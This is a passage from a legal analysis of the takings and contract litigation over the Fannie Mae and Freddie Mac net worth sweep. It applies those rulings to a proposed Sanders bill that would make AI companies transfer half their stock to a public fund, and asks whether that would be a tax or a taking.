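O'Malley applied the same Delaware test under which Starr had lost, and held that the takings and illegal exaction claims shareholders had brought on their own behalf belonged to the companies. She treated the sweep as an overpayment by the companies, as the court had treated AIG's issue of stock, so the shareholders' loss followed from the companies' loss. The shareholders could not rely on the exception for cases involving controlling shareholders, because Delaware had abolished it while the appeal was pending.

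The shareholders made their best reply in a petition that Owl Creek and other investment funds filed with the Supreme Court in July 2022. They argued that the sweep had not necessarily harmed the companies. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court had found that nothing about the sweep stopped the companies from operating "at full steam." The sweep changed who would get the profits, by moving all the remaining value from the classes of stock held by private investors to the class held by the government. A company has no interest of its own in which shareholders receive its dividends, so the investors bore the loss.

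The funds asked the Court to imagine a slightly different sweep, in which the companies could decide whether to pay a dividend but any dividend had to go to the Treasury. The companies could then keep as much capital as they liked, so only the other shareholders would have a complaint, and they would be exactly as badly off as under the real sweep.

Two Supreme Court cases gave this argument some support. In *American Power & Light* (1945), regulators had ordered a company to make accounting entries that left less money available for dividends. The Court let a shareholder challenge the order because it hurt him without reducing the company's assets. In *Alleghany* (1957), the Court let ordinary shareholders challenge a plan to issue preferred stock convertible into ordinary shares, which threatened to dilute their holdings.

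The Department of Justice answered that the sweep, unlike the order in *American Power & Light*, took money out of the companies. Owl Creek's own complaint said the government had "expropriated hundreds of billions of dollars in net worth from the Companies." The Department also cited a ruling about a shareholder who had stripped a company and taken its business. In that case, value had moved from one shareholder to another, but the claim still belonged to the company. The Department said that if a fall in the value of the shares were enough to make a claim direct, every claim would be direct.

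To test this answer, suppose a company has $50 million to spare, the government's preferred stock entitles it to $10 million of that, and the government sweeps the whole $50 million. If the company had been about to pay the other $40 million to its ordinary shareholders, they lose $40 million, but the company is no poorer because it would have paid out the money anyway. If the company had been going to keep the $40 million, the sweep makes the company poorer, and the shareholders lose only because they own it.

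The Treasury could veto dividends from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to anyone else, so without the sweep the extra money would probably have stayed in the companies for some years. The Department was therefore right about the cash. But the sweep also ended the other shareholders' claim on whatever the companies might earn or be worth later, and calling the sweep an overpayment leaves out that loss. According to the Fed Circuit Blog's *Cacciapalle v. United States*, Cacciapalle's petition said the 2008 terms gave private shareholders a right to dividends if the Treasury received more than its 10 percent.

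The overpayment label has another weakness. O'Malley wrote that the companies had overpaid in exchange for the conservatorship, which began in 2008. But Owl Creek complained only about the 2012 change, in which the Treasury put in no new money.

The funds also made a good argument that if the government compensated the companies, the sweep would require them to pay the money straight back to the Treasury. The rule that a claim belongs to the company assumes that shareholders benefit when the company recovers, and here they would not have. O'Malley did not address this problem.

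She had a stronger answer to the shareholders' argument from *Collins*, in which the Supreme Court described the transfer of value to the Treasury as a "pocketbook injury" to them. That passage was about whether they had been hurt enough to bring any case in federal court. The Court had not decided whether their claim under the 2008 Act was direct or derivative.

The companies now keep their profits while the Treasury's liquidation preference grows by the same amount, which is close to the hypothetical the funds put to the Court. A shareholder challenging these terms could argue that no cash is leaving the companies. But the government could reply that the companies are giving it a larger preference for nothing. Starr made a similar claim, that AIG had issued its stock too cheaply, and the Federal Circuit treated that claim as belonging to AIG rather than to its shareholders.

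The AIG ruling had suggested that taking existing shares might be a separate harm to their owners. In *Fairholme*, O'Malley said that this passage concerned the exception Delaware has since abolished. A government lawyer might quote her to argue that owners have no direct claim even when the government seizes their shares outright. That argument should fail because seizing shares takes nothing from the company, so under the ordinary test the claim would belong to the owner.

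### Why the companies' own claim failed

Barrett's suit on the companies' behalf avoided all of these problems, but the D.C. Circuit had already read the 2008 Act as ending shareholders' right to bring such suits. O'Malley held that the earlier ruling bound Barrett on his contract and fiduciary duty claims, because the plaintiffs who lost that case had represented shareholders like him. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on constitutional claims, however. O'Malley left open whether the Act barred those too, and rejected Barrett's on their merits.

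Barrett argued that the sweep had deprived the companies of all economic use of their net worth. O'Malley reasoned that ownership includes the right to exclude others, and that a financial company lacks that right against the government whenever the government can lawfully put it into conservatorship or receivership. In a receivership, an agency takes over a failed company, usually to sell what it owns and pay its creditors. Congress gave the FHFA power to do either to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. O'Malley concluded that from then on the companies could not exclude the government from their assets, including their net worth, and so had no property interest on which to base a takings claim. The Act also let the FHFA put the public's interests first, so the companies could not complain when it did. She added that both boards had consented to the conservatorships.

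The argument rests on two older Federal Circuit rulings about seized financial institutions. In *California Housing Securities* (1992), a shareholder claimed that the government had taken property by seizing Saratoga, a savings and loan association. The court answered that because Saratoga had chosen to operate in a regulated business, it had no right to keep the government out when the government could legally impose a conservatorship or receivership.

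In *Golden Pacific Bancorp* (1994), the plaintiffs included shareholders of a bank that the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, had put into receivership. The court held that the bank could not exclude the Comptroller when the law allowed him to inspect it or place it in receivership, and that investors in such a highly regulated business had no historically rooted expectation that the government would compensate them if he did so.

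Both results make sense. A bank takes deposits on the understanding that regulators will supervise it and may close it. If regulators had to pay the owners whenever they closed a bank, the public would in effect be insuring shareholders against failure.

But both cases were about the seizure itself, while Barrett was challenging something the conservator did four years later. A conservator may need to enter the offices, replace the managers and sell a division, and the company cannot stop this. That doesn't mean the conservator can give the company's money to the Treasury without anyone having a claim to compensation. Barrett pointed out in the petition to the Supreme Court that the court in *California Housing* had said the owners had less than the full bundle of property rights, not that they had none. The Federal Circuit had also held in *First Hartford* (1999) that a shareholder had a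 property interest in any surplus left after the liquidation of a failed bank.

O'Malley filled the gap by pointing to the FHFA's unusually broad powers. Banking regulators act under a different statute, and she stressed that the FHFA could act against the companies' interests. On this reasoning, the broader the powers Congress gives a conservator, the less property the company can later say the government took.

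Barrett objected that this lets Congress avoid paying for property by passing a law first. He relied on a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court said a government may not turn private property into public property simply by declaring it so. He also cited the dispute over President Nixon's papers, which Congress took control of by statute in 1974. The Supreme Court upheld the statute, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1992 that the government had taken Nixon's property, because presidents since George Washington had treated their papers as their own. If O'Malley had taken the same approach in Barrett's case, she would have asked what rights companies in conservatorship had traditionally kept in their earnings, and the breadth of the 2008 Act would not have settled the matter.

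There is a better defense of O'Malley's result than the one she gave. The Treasury took profits that the companies earned after 2008, while they depended on its promise of funding. The companies had never held those profits free of the FHFA's powers, so it is easier to argue that their right to the profits was limited from the start. This defense is weaker against people who bought shares before Congress passed the Act, because the conservatorships followed within weeks and left them little time to sell after learning of the new risk. But O'Malley said in a footnote that her reasoning would also defeat the shareholders' own takings claims.

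It is also odd that the court decided such a large question without hearing argument on it. Barrett noted in the petition that the government had not disputed the companies' property interest on appeal and that the government's lawyer had told the judges, "We have not briefed this."

Barrett's illegal exaction claim failed because *Collins* had found that the 2008 Act authorized the sweep. The broad FHFA powers that made the sweep lawful also defeated his takings claim, because they left the companies without a property interest that could be taken. The court disposed of the remaining claims more quickly.

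| Claim | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The FHFA breached a fiduciary duty to shareholders | The 2008 Act let it disregard their interests |
| The Treasury breached a fiduciary duty as controlling shareholder | The claim rested on state law, which the Court of Federal Claims could not enforce here |
| The FHFA broke an unwritten contract with the companies to restore them to health | Even if there was such a contract, its purpose was not to benefit shareholders directly |
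| Stopping shareholders from suing for the companies was itself a taking | The D.C. Circuit had not barred constitutional claims, and Cacciapalle identified no other valid claim |
| The law unconstitutionally protected the FHFA's director from removal | No further remedy was available |

Owl Creek's petition warned that the ruling gave the government "a simple map for corporate takeovers," in which Congress passes a law like the 2008 Act, an agency takes control, and the shareholders have nobody to sue. The warning is fair for companies already under such a law, but no such law covers AI companies. If Congress passed one and an agency seized an AI company a month later, the owners could argue that *California Housing* and *Golden Pacific* rested on a long history of bank regulation, and that their business had no such history. O'Malley relied on the history of bank regulation as well as on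 the 2008 Act, and did not say whether the Act alone would have been enough.

The Supreme Court denied the shareholders' petitions on January 9, 2023, including the one in *Cacciapalle v. United States* (SCOTUSblog). It therefore did not decide whether the right to future dividends is property that the Takings Clause protects.

### The attack on the conservatorships themselves

Most shareholders accepted the 2008 takeover and objected only to the sweep. A bank, an individual investor and an Austin police pension fund also challenged the takeover itself, in a suit filed in June 2013. They said the companies had been solvent and had not needed a rescue. They alleged that the FHFA had obtained the boards' consent through misrepresentation and duress, and that the law had shielded the directors from liability for agreeing. Shareholders then lost their votes, meetings, dividends and New York Stock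 Exchange listing.

O'Malley (2022) rejected this suit in *Washington Federal v. United States*, on the same day as the *Fairholme* decision. The 2008 Act listed twelve grounds for a conservatorship, including the company's consent, and gave the company 30 days to ask a district court to remove the conservator. Neither company did so.

The government argued that the suit was therefore years too late. O'Malley ruled that the usual six-year limit applied to claims for money, so the shareholders had sued in time. But they could not use a claim for money to argue that the conservatorships were unlawful. She relied on a 2001 case in which a coal company, Rith Energy, was refused a mining permit. Rith began the challenge Congress had provided for, dropped it, and then sued for a taking. The Federal Circuit let it argue that a lawful refusal had taken its property, but not that the refusal was unlawful.

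That rule ended both the illegal exaction claim and the takings claim, because both depended on the conservatorships being unlawful. O'Malley added that the takings claim would have failed even if the shareholders had accepted that the conservatorships were lawful, because investors in such highly regulated companies, under a conservator with such broad powers, had no property interest that could support it. The reasoning in the *Fairholme* footnote thus became one of the grounds for a decision. She also found that the takings claim belonged to the companies.

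The 30-day rule is harsh in practice. The directors who could have sued had just agreed to the takeover, and the FHFA then controlled the companies. O'Malley said the shareholders could have sued on the companies' behalf within the 30 days, but this is doubtful because the Act transferred the shareholders' powers to the FHFA as soon as it became conservator. The D.C. Circuit later refused to make an exception for cases where the FHFA would have to decide whether to sue itself.

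If Congress set a similar deadline in a law about AI companies, owners who thought a takeover was illegal would have to challenge it at once. If they missed the deadline, they could still seek compensation, but they would have to argue that the takeover, though lawful, had taken their property.

### *Fisher*: no second attempt

Three other shareholders, Bryndon Fisher, Bruce Reid and Erick Shipmon, had also sued on the companies' behalf. They said the sweep had given the Treasury a windfall of about $81 billion from Fannie Mae and $52 billion from Freddie Mac. *Fisher v. United States* (Stark, 2025) held on August 12, 2025, that the Federal Circuit's earlier judgment against Barrett barred their suit.

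Claim preclusion prevents a party from bringing the same claim again after losing it. Fisher and the others had not been plaintiffs in Barrett's case, but the company is the real party in a derivative suit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already lost this claim, so no other shareholder could bring it for them.

Fisher's group argued that Barrett had represented the companies badly. It said the *Fairholme* plaintiffs had cared more about their own claims, which would have paid shareholders directly, and had neglected the companies' claim on appeal. Judge Leonard Stark replied that an exception for inadequate representation, if there was one, would require representation so deficient that even the opposing side could see it. Barrett had won in the trial court, defended that ruling on appeal and asked the Supreme Court to review his defeat. Fisher's group had also filed its own brief in *Fairholme*,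 making essentially the same arguments.

Their other argument relied on *Tyler v. Hennepin County*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. A Minnesota law let the government sell a home for unpaid taxes and keep all the proceeds, even if they exceeded the debt. The state argued that people owned their homes subject to this law and so had no right to the surplus. The Court disagreed, saying a state may not "sidestep the Takings Clause by disavowing traditional property interests." Fisher's group said the Federal Circuit had let Congress do the same to the companies' net worth.

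Stark held that only a momentous change in the law could defeat claim preclusion, if any change could. His example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools. He also saw no conflict with *Fairholme*, because O'Malley had considered history and precedent before turning to the 2008 Act.

His view of preclusion was well supported, since the doctrine is meant to stop people from reopening lost cases whenever the law develops. His reading of *Fairholme* is harder to accept. The history in that opinion consists of a general statement about the right to exclude and the two rulings from the 1990s, neither of which concerned a conservator giving away a company's profits. *Tyler* also makes it harder to argue that a company loses its property because Congress has given an agency power over it by law. The best distinction between the cases is that homeowners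 have an old and well-documented right to the surplus from a tax sale, while nobody had shown a similar tradition for companies under a conservator as powerful as the FHFA.

Even if Fisher's group had won, the ordinary shareholders might have gained little unless the court had also changed the present terms. Under those terms, if the government had paid the companies $133 billion, the Treasury's liquidation preference would have risen by the same amount in the next quarter.

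Claim preclusion affects only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their shareholders. The owners of another company could sue over a different takeover and rely on *Tyler* from the start. But Stark also held that *Tyler* had not overruled *Fairholme*, so the Court of Federal Claims must still follow O'Malley's reasoning where it applies. Only the Supreme Court, Congress or the full Federal Circuit could change that.

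## The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contract suit that won $812 million

Some of the investors who lost in the Court of Federal Claims also sued in a federal district court in Washington, where they won on the narrower claim that the net worth sweep had violated the terms of their shares. A jury awarded them $612.4 million in 2023, and interest raised the judgment to $812 million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the judgment on July 24, 2026, so it stands unless the Supreme Court reverses it.

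### The contract in a share

A share is a contract between its owner and the company. Its terms include the stock certificate, the charter, the bylaws and the corporate law that governs the company. Congress wrote the charters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so their shareholders' contracts also include the 2008 Act that let the FHFA take control.

The shareholders relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that courts read into contracts. It bars a party from acting arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that defeats the other party's reasonable expectations. The shareholders did not claim that anyone had promised them a dividend. Delaware law applied to Fannie Mae's shares and Virginia law to Freddie Mac's.

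Suppose the directors of a small company pay no dividends for five years because they are building a factory. Shareholders have no complaint, since anyone who buys a share knows this can happen. Now suppose the directors sign an agreement that gives one investor all the profits above a small reserve, with no end date. The other shareholders still have a right to dividends on paper, but they will never receive any. The sweep did this to private shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

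The contract theory also avoided the rule that had defeated Starr and the takings plaintiffs, because shareholders who sue over the terms of their own shares are asserting their own claim, not the company's. The Federal Circuit had described the sweep as an overpayment by the companies, and that is still binding in takings law. But the same act can also breach a contract with the shareholders.

### Two juries

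The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard two suits filed in 2013. One was a class action for owners of Freddie Mac's ordinary shares and of both companies' junior preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares but behind the Treasury's. A smaller group of junior preferred shareholders, known as the Berkley plaintiffs, brought the other. Neither suit covered owners of Fannie Mae's ordinary shares, who get nothing from the judgment.

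After the D.C. Circuit revived some of the contract claims in 2017, the trial judge dismissed all but the one about dividends. The first jury heard that claim in the fall of 2022 and could not agree. A second jury, in the summer of 2023, found for every group of plaintiffs. The FHFA asked the judge, Royce Lamberth, to overturn the verdict. He refused in March 2025, finding ample evidence that the sweep was still harming shareholders, according to *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac*, a page by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represented the class.

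Witnesses told the jury that the sweep was unprecedented, though a new measure is not necessarily unfair. The evidence about timing was stronger. Two weeks before the announcement, the Treasury and the FHFA received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the 10 percent dividend. The official reason for the sweep was that the companies kept borrowing to pay that dividend. Yet officials responded to the report with what Ginsburg, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, called a "renewed push" to put the sweep in place.

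Such evidence could have little effect in *Collins*, but it was central to the contract case. On appeal, the FHFA did not contest the evidence about what shareholders had reasonably expected, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to review that part of the verdict.

### Why *Collins* did not bar damages

The FHFA mainly argued that *Collins* had already settled the matter. The 2008 Act forbids courts to "restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator, and the Supreme Court had said that this provision protects the agency's business decisions from judicial review. The FHFA argued that the jury had reviewed such a decision when it found the sweep unreasonable.

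Ginsburg replied that *Collins* was about cancelling the sweep, not about damages. The justices had even called the provision an "anti-injunction clause." Unlike an order cancelling the sweep, a damages award lets the FHFA keep it and even adopt another one.

He also drew on the D.C. Circuit's 2017 ruling, which had looked at another part of the Act that lets the conservator cancel burdensome contracts within a reasonable time after its appointment. That power would be pointless if the companies' contracts stopped binding them as soon as the FHFA took over.

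The FHFA's second argument from *Collins* was that a jury could not find it had acted unreasonably, because the Supreme Court had held that the agency could reasonably have concluded that the sweep was in the public interest. Ginsburg answered that the Court and the jury had decided different questions. A city may have good reasons to let a landlord rebuild an apartment block, and the landlord may still owe damages to a tenant whose lease the work makes useless. The Yale Journal on Regulation discussed the decision under the heading "Contracts in Administrative-Law Clothing," which fits a case where the defendant was an agency but the legal question was about a contract.

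The agency's best argument was that the Act is part of the shareholders' contracts, so they should have expected that the conservator might put the public's interests ahead of the company's, as the Act allows. Ginsburg accepted that the Act affects what shareholders could reasonably expect, but did not think it settled the question. The trial judge had told the jurors that the Act was part of the contracts and that the FHFA could act in its own interests, and hence the public's. They could still find a breach if the agency's use of that power arbitrarily or unreasonably defeated the shareholders' expectations.

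This is probably the most debatable step in the opinion. Congress had allowed the conservator to act in its own interest on the public's behalf, and the opinion leaves the jury to decide how far a shareholder should have expected it to do so. One jury could not agree on an answer. Still, permission to favor the public does not obviously include permission to give one shareholder everything, and the FHFA's reading would have left the other shareholders with no expectations that a court could protect.

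### Broad discretion and specific permission

The implied covenant fills gaps in a contract but cannot override what the contract expressly allows. The FHFA said there was no gap, because the Act let it do whatever it determined was in the best interests of the company or the agency.

Ginsburg held that such broad discretion gives a court more reason to apply the covenant. When a contract lets one side do what it thinks best, the covenant still requires that side to decide in good faith. The FHFA cited cases in which courts had refused to apply the covenant, but the contracts in two of them contained other safeguards. One let limited partners remove the general partner only if 75 percent of the partnership interests agreed and they judged in good faith that removal was necessary. The other let majority investors act in their own interest, but if a change hurt one class of investors disproportionately,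 most of that class had to consent. The 2008 Act gave the shareholders no such protection.

The ruling therefore depends on how Congress wrote the law. If Congress copied the 2008 Act for AI companies, shareholders could bring the same claim. If it expressly let the agency pay all of a company's profits to the Treasury, the covenant would have no gap to fill. Shareholders would then have to claim a taking, and the Federal Circuit's 2022 *Fairholme* decision suggests that the same broad powers could be used against them there too.

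The FHFA also argued that the shareholders had sued too early. It said they were complaining about dividends that the companies might have paid one day, and neither Delaware nor Virginia lets someone sue over a promise before it is broken if they have already completed their own side of the contract. Shareholders complete their side when they pay for their shares. Ginsburg held that the breach had already happened, because the duty to act in good faith is continuous and the FHFA broke it in August 2012 by ending any possibility of a dividend.

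The shareholders also claimed that the sweep destroyed their right to a payment if the companies ever closed. The trial judge dismissed that claim in 2018 as premature, because the obligation to pay would arise only in the future.

### One day's fall in the share price

The shareholders had to prove their loss with reasonable certainty. They pointed to the roughly $1.6 billion in value that the companies' ordinary and junior preferred shares lost on August 17, 2012, the day of the announcement. This approach uses a share's price just before the news as its but-for value and measures the loss as the drop from that price to the price just after.

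The FHFA objected that the shares recovered some of the loss in the following weeks. Its expert had prepared an event study, which separates a share's response to news from its usual movements. The study found five days in October 2012 when the shares beat their expected returns by between 3.7 and 12.9 percent. It also listed good news from about the same time. A Fannie Mae survey found growing confidence in the housing recovery, the FHFA predicted that the companies would need less money from the Treasury, and Freddie Mac announced that a court had dismissed a securities fraud suit against it. Ginsburg held that the jury could attribute the recovery to this news rather than to investors' second thoughts about the sweep.

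That was a permissible reading of the evidence, but if the sweep had ended all hope of dividends, news of better profits should not have helped private shareholders at all. The likely explanation is that investors thought the government or a court might someday undo the sweep. If so, the one-day fall measured a loss that investors still thought was partly reversible.

The FHFA also argued that the same amendment had made the companies shrink their mortgage holdings faster, and that this might have caused part of the fall in share prices. Any event study has trouble separating the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. The shareholders' expert, Dr. Mason, had not measured the two effects separately, but he testified that the sweep was the overriding cause, and other witnesses said the faster reduction made little difference. Mason also testified that the $1.6 billion of harm persisted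 at the time of trial. The FHFA did not rebut that testimony, and Ginsburg declined to reweigh the evidence.

The verdict was about 38 percent of the $1.6 billion, perhaps partly because the larger figure included Fannie Mae's common shares, whose owners were not in the case.

Shareholders of an AI company could use the same method if its shares traded every day and the government's announcement came as a surprise. In a company with 100 million shares, a fall from $2 to $1.50 would be a $50 million loss. If the news leaked over several weeks, the fall on the day of the announcement would show only part of the loss. If the shares did not trade publicly, the owners would need other evidence, such as the share price in a recent private investment.

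### Buyers who came later

By the time of the trial, many of the shares had new owners. The FHFA said that people who bought after August 2012 could not sue over a breach that had happened to someone else.

Delaware and Virginia have the same statute, which gives the buyer of a security "all rights in the security" that the seller had. Delaware's courts distinguish rights that are part of the share from rights that are personal to its owner. An investor who was tricked into buying a share keeps the fraud claim after selling it, but a claim that the company harmed the share itself by violating its charter passes to the buyer. Ginsburg treated the sweep as a harm to the share itself because it removed the prospect of dividends, which made the share less valuable to whoever owned it.

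The FHFA cited a 2025 ruling that someone who buys a share does not acquire the right to a dividend already declared. Ginsburg said that case was different because one missed payment hurts the person who should have received it but does not reduce the share's value to the next owner.

The result for Freddie Mac is less secure. Neither side could find a Virginia case on the question, so Ginsburg predicted that Virginia's courts would follow Delaware's, as they often do in corporate law. Ohio's supreme court had read Ohio's version of the statute differently in 2019, but that case involved what Ginsburg regarded as a personal claim.

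Under this rule, damages can go to someone other than the person who lost money. Suppose Ann owns a share worth $2 the day before the announcement. It falls to $1, and she sells it to Ben for that price in 2013. Ann has lost a dollar, but Ben has the claim. Ann would receive nothing, because the classes covered people who owned shares when the judge certified the classes, or who bought from those owners before the final judgment. In theory the price Ben paid her included the claim, but a buyer in 2013 would not have paid much for the chance of a verdict ten years later.

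The rule can still be defended, because without it lawyers would have to trace every share back to its owner on one day in 2012, and buyers would hold shares without the power to enforce their terms. But owners of an AI company who sold their shares after a takeover might also transfer their legal claims to the buyer.

### What the courts refused to award

The shareholders had wanted much more than $1.6 billion. One of their theories was that they should receive the dividends the companies would eventually have paid them. The trial judge rejected this theory before the first trial as too speculative. The Treasury could veto any dividend to private shareholders, so it was hard to say when the companies would have paid one, or how much.

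The Berkley plaintiffs appealed over two other measures, each worth about $48 billion. The first was restitution, which would have returned what investors originally paid for the shares. The trial judge thought the 2008 Act ruled out every remedy of this kind. Ginsburg said this went too far, because the test is a remedy's effect on the conservator, not its legal label. But restitution failed that test too, because shareholders who got their money back would have to give up their shares, and the companies would have to reorganize their capital.

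The second measure was reliance damages, which repay what someone spent because they trusted a contract. Here that again meant the purchase price. Courts normally prefer expectation damages, which put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. Suppose an investor paid $25 for a preferred share in 2007, and the share was worth $2 just before the sweep and $1 just after. Expectation damages would be $1. Reliance damages would be $25, which would also repay the $23 that the investor had lost before the sweep, mostly in the housing crash.

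Ginsburg found no reason to think that Delaware or Virginia would allow an award 30 times the expectation damages. After the D.C. Circuit's 2017 ruling, the plaintiffs had also listed reliance damages among the sums they might seek, but they did not develop the theory for four years.

His test for restitution may limit other large claims. He cited with approval *Jacobs v. FHFA*, a 2018 decision in which another appeals court refused to award damages that would reverse the payments made under the sweep and deter the agency from continuing it. A claim for everything the Treasury gained would probably fail for the same reason. The $1.6 billion claim avoided this problem partly because it was much smaller.

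### The award beside the Treasury's receipts

By the end of 2022, the sweep had brought the Treasury $151.2 billion more than the old dividend would have. The $812 million judgment is about 0.5% of that. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion, so the judgment equals a little over two days of that year's payments.

The shareholders sued the FHFA, as conservator, and the two companies. The Treasury was not a defendant, and it keeps what it received. Under the present terms, though, the Treasury's liquidation preference grows by whatever the companies earn, so paying damages should slow that growth and leave the Treasury bearing the cost on paper.

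The private shareholders lost less than the full $151.2 billion. Without the sweep, most of that money would probably have stayed in the companies for years, with the shareholders' claims to it ranking behind the Treasury's. The low share price in August 2012 reflected this.

But the price was also low because investors doubted that the government would let them share in a recovery. A government that has controlled a company for four years has had plenty of time to create such doubts. If it then takes the profits, a one-day fall from a depressed price will understate the losses it has caused the owners since the takeover began. Officials who looked only at the money would conclude that the sweep had paid off very well, even after losing in court.

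An AI company's share price would start at a very different level from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's, and the one-day fall could be enormous if the government announced a sweep while investors still had high hopes for the company's profits. The government would owe much less in damages for the same sweep if it first took control and waited for the price to sink.

### Could the government do it again?

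Ginsburg argued that damages would not restrain the FHFA. If the agency sold new shares and later imposed another sweep, he wrote, the new shareholders "could no longer argue the sweep was unprecedented," because the first sweep would have shown them what the agency considers reasonable.

No such shareholders were before the court, so a later court need not follow the remark. If it did, they would lose only one argument, and could still argue that a second sweep was arbitrary for other reasons, such as its timing. They could also argue, as the first shareholders could not, that because a jury has found the 2012 sweep to be a breach of contract, people may reasonably expect the government not to repeat it.

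The remark was about new shares. Someone who buys an existing share gets the seller's rights, and could argue that these include expectations from before 2012. The FHFA would reply that expectations can change, since the D.C. Circuit had already told the trial judge to consider whether the 2008 Act and the conservatorships changed them. Ginsburg did not have to resolve this.

The government may feel the effect first when it sells its stakes. *Michael Burry Says It’s “Good News” for Fannie and Freddie* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president said the government was still considering a sale. Careful buyers of new shares would pay less if they thought another sweep was possible, or would insist on an express written promise against one, which would protect them much better than the implied covenant. For AI investors, the remark raises the question of whether public warnings about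 a takeover could weaken their claims in the same way.

### The deadline for Supreme Court review

The FHFA asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they refused on October 16, 2026. The agency then had 90 days, until January 14, 2027, to ask the Supreme Court to review the case. No petition was publicly known by early December. Ehsan wrote that Hamish Hume, a lawyer for the shareholders, told reporters the payout would be roughly $1 billion.

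If the FHFA petitions, its most promising question is probably whether damages "affect" the work of a conservator. The word is broad, and an agency that expects to pay a billion dollars for a decision may well decide differently. At the hearing in April 2026, the D.C. Circuit's judges questioned Hume about how his theory fit with *Collins*, according to *Litigator of the Week*, an interview with him. But the justices called the provision an anti-injunction clause, and *Jacobs* left room for an appropriate claim for contract damages. The FHFA would therefore struggle to show that the appeals courts disagree, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

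## The Sanders plan to transfer half the stock of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to make healthy AI companies give up half their stock for nothing, whereas the government received its stock in 2008 as part of a rescue. His New York Times article of June 1, 2026, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as targets, and he introduced a bill on June 18. The bill has not become law, and no court has ruled on anything quite like it. Because the bill would make companies issue new shares, the most directly relevant ruling on the 2008 takeovers is the Federal Circuit's 2017 AIG decision, which is still binding.

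### What the bill would require

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the transfer an excise tax, which is a tax usually applied to a particular product or activity. The tax would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Chipmakers would therefore be covered as well as the developers Sanders named. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to the AI part.

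Companies could pay only in newly issued stock, and each would have to issue enough for the Treasury to hold half of every class of its shares. The bill would override any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it can issue, and any rule that shareholders must approve new ones. At AIG, a charter limit kept the government from converting its whole stake until a reverse stock split reduced the number of shares outstanding.

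Sanders describes the tax as a one-time charge, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury the same number. A company that underpaid the tax would have to give up more stock, enough to bring the government's stake to at least 60 percent.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares in a public fund. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as its holdings allowed. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority. At a company with many small shareholders, it could usually win shareholder votes too, because some other shareholders would not vote or would side with it.

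The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company," and nobody could sue them for it. These provisions are more explicit than the 2008 Act's reference to the interests of "the Agency," and would make it hard for shareholders to claim a breach of fiduciary duty or of the implied covenant.

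Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, from an annual payout of 5 percent. The source of the cash is unclear. Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government might have to sell shares and shrink its stake.

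### Is it a tax or a taking?

The bill offers the companies and their shareholders no compensation. Somin argued on June 5, before the text was public, that the plan was therefore an unconstitutional taking. He reasoned that stock is private property, and that seizing half of someone's house is as much a taking as seizing all of it. He cited *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for cable equipment.

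Somin thought that calling the transfer a tax would not stop it from being a taking. If it did, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. He accepted that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, but thought this plan was clearly a taking, partly because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose work the bill puts into practice, give the most developed reply. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they argued that governments have long collected taxes in forms other than cash, and that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. Their main precedent is a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in empty shells. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a later article defending the bill, they noted that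 the Court had treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and said that corporate stock readily fits the same pattern.

The oyster case is weaker support than it seems. The government relied on it in *Horne*, the 2015 case about raisins, and lost. The Court held that requiring growers to give up part of their crop, 47 percent in one of the years at issue, was a taking. It explained that the oysters had belonged to Maryland, which could charge people for harvesting them, while the raisins belonged to the growers.

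Sanders's bill seems to treat AI like the oysters, declaring it "a public resource" because companies built it from humanity's books, code and conversations. Somin answered that almost every product depends on knowledge other people created, and that if companies used creative work illegally, the people who made it can sue. Giving stock to the Treasury would not compensate those people. Declaring AI a public resource is also unlikely to be enough, since the Supreme Court said in 1980 that a government cannot turn private property into public property just by saying so.

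The professors think the hardest legal question for the plan is whether stock is fungible, or interchangeable with other assets of the same kind, as money is. On one reading of the cases, a demand for fungible assets is a tax, while a demand for a specific asset is a taking. Investors often treat publicly traded stock as equivalent to cash, but no court has decided whether it is fungible in this sense. It would be harder to argue that stock is fungible if it does not trade publicly or carries special voting rights.

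Bearer-Friend and Polcz also cited *Tyler*, the 2023 case about a home sold for unpaid taxes, for the rule that a government may seize property to cover a tax debt but may not keep more than it is owed. The homeowner owed a sum of money, but under the Sanders bill a company would owe half its stock, whatever that was worth, so a court would have no separate debt to compare with the seizure. The professors also had not proposed a controlling stake, and their defense fits a small levy better than it fits this bill.

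Congress could make the plan look more like a tax by charging a sum of money and letting companies pay in cash or stock. The plan could still be challenged as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A tax on owning property is the standard example. The professors conceded that their tax would probably look like a property tax in its economic effect, though they thought it was far from certain which taxes the requirement covers. Dividing a tax on AI companies by population would be unworkable, because most of the companies are in a few states.

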